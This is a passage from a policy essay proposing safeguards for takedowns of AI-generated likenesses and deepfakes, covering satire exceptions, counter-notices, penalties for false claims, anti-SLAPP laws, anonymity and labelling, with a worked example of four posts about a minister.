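A deception test protects most satire but not a journalist who broadcasts part of a convincing fake to expose it. The law should state explicitly that satire, criticism, news reporting and the disclosure of wrongdoing are lawful uses of a likeness. It should also require claimants to explain on the complaint form why none of these exceptions applies. A press officer who has to explain in writing why a post is not satire may decide not to send the complaint, and if she does send it, the platform can check her explanation. If it is still unclear whether an exception applies, the platform should leave the post up. Justice Bhambhani took a similar approach in Alakh Pandey's case when he said that personality rights must not suppress information about wrongdoing.

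Supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act have argued that it already has this protection. Bond pointed out that its definition of an intimate image comes from a 2022 statute with an exception for matters of public concern. But according to his citations, the definition and the exception are in different subsections, and the Act borrows only the definition. Congress could settle whether the exception applies by adding a sentence to the Act. CDT (2025) and other civil-liberties groups had warned senators that the takedown system would remove speech that was not intimate-image abuse.

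Victims have reason to fear an exception for satire and criticism. Men who post fake nudes of a politician may call them satire, and a former partner may say he is exposing a woman's hypocrisy. In fast-track takedowns, the exception should cover reporting on an image and showing a censored version of it, but not showing the uncensored image. Platforms could still remove the *South Park* clip of a naked President Trump if a fan posted it uncensored, so the exception would leave some political art unprotected. A platform could allow such a clip after an appeal when the joke is obvious and the person shown holds public office.

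Scammers will also abuse the exception, as the fake news of Sadhguru's arrest suggests. The exception should therefore not protect a post that uses a false story to sell something, however the post is laid out.

### Notice and a safe way to reply

After removing a post, a platform should tell the uploader which rule it applied, whether a government or a private person complained, and how to respond. Without this notice, the uploader can't get a mistake corrected. If the complaint came from a public official about public conduct, the platform should also name the official, but it should keep victims of intimate-image abuse anonymous.

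Even an anonymous notice can endanger a victim. Harlan and colleagues warn that abusers who learn a victim is trying to remove an image may quickly make and post new versions. If a victim says she is at risk, the platform could delay the notice until it has blocked copies and she has had time to get help. The Regulatory Review adds that victims may be harmed further if their personal information leaks through the complaint process, so the platform should collect as little of it as possible.

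Uploaders should not need much courage to reply to a takedown notice. Sending a copyright counter-notice takes courage because it exposes the sender to a lawsuit. Goldman (2026), in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, describes how stressful he found it to send one, and says that people who understand the risks may sensibly accept a bogus removal instead.

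Critics who use a lawyer to shield themselves may only shift the risk to the lawyer. In one case Goldman discusses, a lawyer sent counter-notices for 17 removed videos on behalf of a YouTube user called "The Exposer". The copyright owner sued the lawyer, alleging that he hadn't watched the videos, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California let that claim go ahead. If the allegation is true, the lawyer was careless, but the case may still make it harder for honest critics to find a lawyer willing to send counter-notices for them.

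A better system would let the claimant and the poster give their details to the platform or an independent body, which would pass messages between them without revealing names. Outside the fast track, the platform would restore the post within two days of a plausible reply from the poster unless it found clear deception. The claimant could then ask a judge to intervene. Anonymous satirists would not need a notary, and people who report fake endorsements would not have to send scammers their home addresses.

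For intimate images, an uploader's reply should never restore the post automatically, because the uploader could falsely claim consent. A trained reviewer should consider the reply while the image stays offline, and the victim should not have to sue to keep it there. As the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* notes, a lawsuit is slow and expensive and may force her to relive the trauma. The drawback is that uploaders with genuine consent, such as a sex worker whose former colleague changes his mind about a film they both agreed to release, might wait weeks to get lawful material back.

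### Why false claimants rarely pay

Penalties for false claims sound like the obvious deterrent. American copyright law has had one since 1998, and it has deterred very few people.

In 2007 an assistant at Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, was searching YouTube for Prince's songs. He put Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her children dancing in the kitchen on a list of more than 200 videos to remove. Universal's guidelines didn't mention fair use. YouTube told Lenz about the removal on 5 June, and her first counter-notice failed because she hadn't properly made it under penalty of perjury. With help from an unpaid lawyer she sent another, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it.

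Lenz sued under section 512(f), which penalizes knowing misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, amended its decision in *Lenz v. Universal Music* in March 2016, nine years after she had uploaded the video. Two of the three judges applied a test of honest belief from an earlier ruling, which protected mistaken copyright owners "even if the copyright owner acted unreasonably". Because senders must at least consider fair use, the judges left a jury to decide whether the assistant's review met that requirement.

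Lenz could also have won by proving wilful blindness, meaning that Universal thought the video was probably fair use and deliberately avoided finding out, but she had no evidence of this. The third judge, Milan Smith, would have ruled for her without a trial. He reasoned that a company that knows it hasn't considered fair use also knows it has no basis for saying the video is unlawful.

The standard makes it easy for a sender with another motive to avoid liability. Channel 781, a volunteer news group in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted clips of city government meetings recorded by the local public-access station. In September 2023 the station sent takedown notices for fifteen of the clips, and YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The EFF, which represents Channel 781, says there was evidence that the station objected to the use of its footage to criticise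 local officials.

A federal judge ruled for the station on 18 August 2026. According to Goldman, in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the employee responsible had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, then reported only the clips that reproduced the station's footage without comment. The judge accepted that his analysis may have been deficient but found that he had believed it, and held that a motive of censorship would make no difference. The ruling doesn't establish that the station wanted to silence anyone. The EFF plans to appeal.

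The law also has gaps that a fraudster can use. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a court has held that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. Someone who back-dates a copy of a critic's article to claim ownership of it could try to use that distinction. Falsely declaring that one may act for the owner is perjury in theory, but Goldman says no one has ever prosecuted a sender for it.

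People who do win usually win because the sender of the takedown notice never appears in court. In one such case in early 2026, a record label asked for about $120,000 and a magistrate judge recommended about $19,000, of which only $360.63 was for lost streaming revenue. In another, a judge awarded $511,000, including fees, over the removal of a profitable island in the video game *Fortnite*. A critic whose video earned nothing would have little lost revenue to claim. The court in Lenz's case allowed token damages, but few people will spend years in court for them.

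Suppose removing a video is worth $10,000 to a politician. A $19,000 penalty deters him only if he thinks he has more than a 53 percent chance of paying it. Even a $511,000 penalty works only if he thinks that chance is above about 2 percent, which is much higher than most senders have reason to expect.

A likeness law could do better by holding professional senders of takedown notices to a stricter standard. A reputation firm, a record company or a minister's press office should be liable for a claim that no reasonable person would have made after watching the post. Fixed damages would help uploaders who lost no money. Platforms could also suspend repeat offenders from their fastest takedown tools. This is cheaper than a lawsuit and works even when the sender lives abroad.

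Someone who reports an intimate image of herself should be liable for a false report only if there is strong evidence that she lied deliberately, and only after an independent reviewer has found the report false. A stricter standard would be cruel, because she may be frightened, may not have watched the whole video, and may mistake another woman's body for her own. Her former partner could also threaten to sue her over any error. Some liars will escape under this rule, but that is better than frightening victims out of reporting.

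### Court orders that name their targets

Judges can keep critical posts out of a list of scams by requiring a reason for each link. The claimant's lawyers would submit a table listing each link with a copy of the post, the right it violates and the words or images that violate it. The judge would order the removal of only those posts with an adequate reason. Adding links later would require a sworn statement and the judge's approval, much as Bhambhani required in Pandey's case. Sudhir Chaudhary's order ran for months, but this one would expire after, say, 28 days unless the claimant renewed it at a hearing that the uploader or an independent lawyer could attend.

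Having a judge read every link would be slow for celebrities with thousands of fakes. At one minute per link, Janhvi Kapoor's list of 6,884 would take almost 115 hours. A judge could have the lawyers sort the links into groups and then check a random sample of each. But if a sample of 100 from the full list contained no criticism, about 200 critical posts could plausibly be among the rest. That risk may be acceptable for a group of pornographic links, where criticism is unlikely, but not for a group labelled "disparaging".

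Private victims need an exception to the rules on new links and expiry. The woman lawyer whose videos kept resurfacing should not have to apply to a judge for each copy. An order against intimate images should cover identical copies automatically and stay in force until someone successfully challenges it.

### Early dismissal and the EU's missed deadline

Some claimants sue mainly to wear a critic down with costs and worry. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. Anti-SLAPP laws let the critic ask a judge to dismiss it early. In California, the critic first shows that the lawsuit concerns protected speech, and the claimant must then show a reasonable chance of winning. Until the judge decides, the two sides usually don't have to exchange evidence, which is often the most expensive part of a lawsuit. If the judge dismisses the case, the claimant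 normally pays the critic's legal fees.

In April 2024, the European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive, often called Daphne's Law after the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. She was facing 48 abusive cases when she was murdered in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*. The directive offers early dismissal and other remedies against manifestly unfounded or abusive civil claims with cross-border implications (IPI, 2026). A blogger may therefore lack this protection if a minister sues them in the country where they both live, over a purely domestic matter, unless national law goes further.

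Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. IPI's *As deadline passes, MFRR renews call for urgent transposition* (2026) reported that day that nearly all were missing it. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy, Spain and Hungary, for failing to report complete measures, and gave them two months to respond. If their answers don't satisfy the Commission, it can issue a formal opinion, the next step towards the EU's Court of Justice, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

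The 14 are more than half of the 26 states that the directive binds. It does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*). A Danish satirist sued under the country's proposed likeness law could therefore not rely on the directive in a Danish court.

Even a good anti-SLAPP law would leave much of the problem unsolved. Early dismissal comes too late if a judge has already ordered a video removed without hearing from the uploader, and it doesn't help when someone complains directly to a platform, because there is no lawsuit to dismiss. A judge who has to decide quickly whether to order a removal should apply the anti-SLAPP test first, with an independent lawyer arguing for the absent critic.

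Anti-SLAPP laws can help victims, since men sometimes sue women who accuse them of abuse. But a woman who sues over a sexual deepfake might face an anti-SLAPP motion claiming that it was satire, and she could give up for fear of having to pay the uploader's lawyers. Lawmakers should exclude claims about intimate images from these laws' rules on legal fees.

### Judicial review before unmasking a critic

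Several Indian judges ordered platforms to identify uploaders before deciding whether their posts were unlawful. Before ordering disclosure, a judge should have the platform notify the uploader, then require evidence that the particular post is unlawful and that the claimant needs the name to pursue the case. The uploader could oppose disclosure anonymously through a lawyer.

In the United States, the protection of anonymous speakers depends partly on the legal procedure used to identify them. The Department of Homeland Security tried to identify people who had posted videos of immigration agents, but withdrew its summonses after critics objected that it was claiming "unlimited subpoena authority". *Digital Review* (2026), published by the media-law group MLRC, reports this and a case in which a federal court in Maryland refused to cancel a copyright subpoena to GoDaddy, a company that registers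 website names. Section 512(h) of US copyright law lets copyright owners request such a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit, and MLRC describes it as a way around the usual protections for anonymity.

Delay can harm a victim, who may need the uploader's name to get a restraining order, and platforms don't keep connection records forever. The platform should save the records on the day of the complaint, even though it can't hand them over yet. If the post is a sexual deepfake, the judge should hear the request within days and need not warn the uploader first if a warning would endanger the victim.

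### A public archive, and labels in place of removal

Governments and courts should publish their removal orders, including the lists of links and the reasons. Lumen's copyright archive is a useful model. An archive of likeness claims should name officials and companies that complain about criticism. For intimate images, it should publish only totals, because a list of links would help people find the images and even a victim's initials might identify her. The safest design would keep the records of intimate-image claims separate and let approved researchers check a sample, but this would make it harder for the public to discover false claims of that kind.

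A label is often enough for realistic satire. The platform would attach a notice that the video is AI-generated, and the notice would stay on when people shared it. This would have helped with the South Korean president's imaginary confession and the parody of Kamala Harris, which both lost their original disclosures as they spread.

A label doesn't help a woman shown in a fake nude, and some investors will still fall for a labeled scam. Labeling a genuine recording "possibly AI-generated" can also do harm, because it helps a politician who lies about the recording cast doubt on it. When a recording is disputed, the platform should say only who disputes it and whether anyone has examined the file.

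### Four posts about one minister

Suppose a minister reports four posts at 9 a.m. on a Monday to a platform that has adopted all of these safeguards. The deadlines below are proposals, not existing law.

| Post | Route | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | Intimate-image form | Hidden at once, confirmed within 24 hours | Removed, with identical copies blocked |
| Fake investment endorsement | Fraud and commercial use | 24 hours | Removed, with payments frozen |
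| AI cartoon | Deception test | 7 days, online meanwhile | Stays up with a label |
| Leaked genuine recording | Disputed authenticity | 7 days for the platform, then a judge if necessary | Stays up |

The sexual deepfake disappears within minutes, because the software detects nudity and the minister has stated that the image shows him and that he did not consent. A moderator confirms the removal by Tuesday morning. The uploader receives a notice that doesn't say who complained, and replies that the image is satire. The image stays offline while a reviewer considers this argument and rejects it, though the uploader may post a censored version. If the minister wants to sue, he can ask a judge for the uploader's name. A schoolteacher would get the same treatment as the minister.

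The second post is an advertisement that uses a copy of the minister's voice to promise to double people's savings. The minister swears that he never recorded it, and its link leads to an investment website. The platform stops the advertisement that afternoon, freezes the advertiser's payments and searches for other advertisements leading to the same site. People who sent money before then may still have lost it.

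The cartoon shows the minister stuffing banknotes into a hat. His office reports it as impersonation, but the form requires an explanation of why a reasonable viewer would believe it and why it is not satire, and the press officer has no good answer. The platform adds a lasting AI label, gives the artist three days to comment, and rejects the complaint the following Monday. The minister can still sue for defamation, but he would have to show early on that he had a reasonable chance of winning, and the artist would stay anonymous unless a judge decided otherwise. If the minister has never taken a bribe, the cartoon is unfair to him and he has to tolerate it.

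The fourth post is a phone recording of the minister accepting an envelope of cash. He swears the recording is a deepfake. It isn't sexual and doesn't sell anything, so neither fast route applies. The platform preserves the file, notes beside the video that he disputes it, and invites the uploader to send the original anonymously to an independent examiner. The examiner finds no sign of fabrication, and the recording stays up. If the minister goes to court, the judge hears the uploader's side before ordering anything. If evidence later shows that he knew the recording was genuine, he pays a penalty for his false statement.

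The platform doesn't know on Monday that the recording is genuine, and an innocent minister would have to endure a fake for the same week. In the earlier detector example, leaving up every video that passed would protect 95 genuine recordings but also keep 45 fakes online while somebody examined them. If voting were due on Thursday, seven days would be far too long. In that case, a judge should be available within 24 hours, and an independent lawyer should speak for an uploader who can't be reached. The judge should order removal only on strong evidence of fabrication. Even with an emergency hearing, a convincing fake released on Wednesday night could mislead voters before anyone proved it false.
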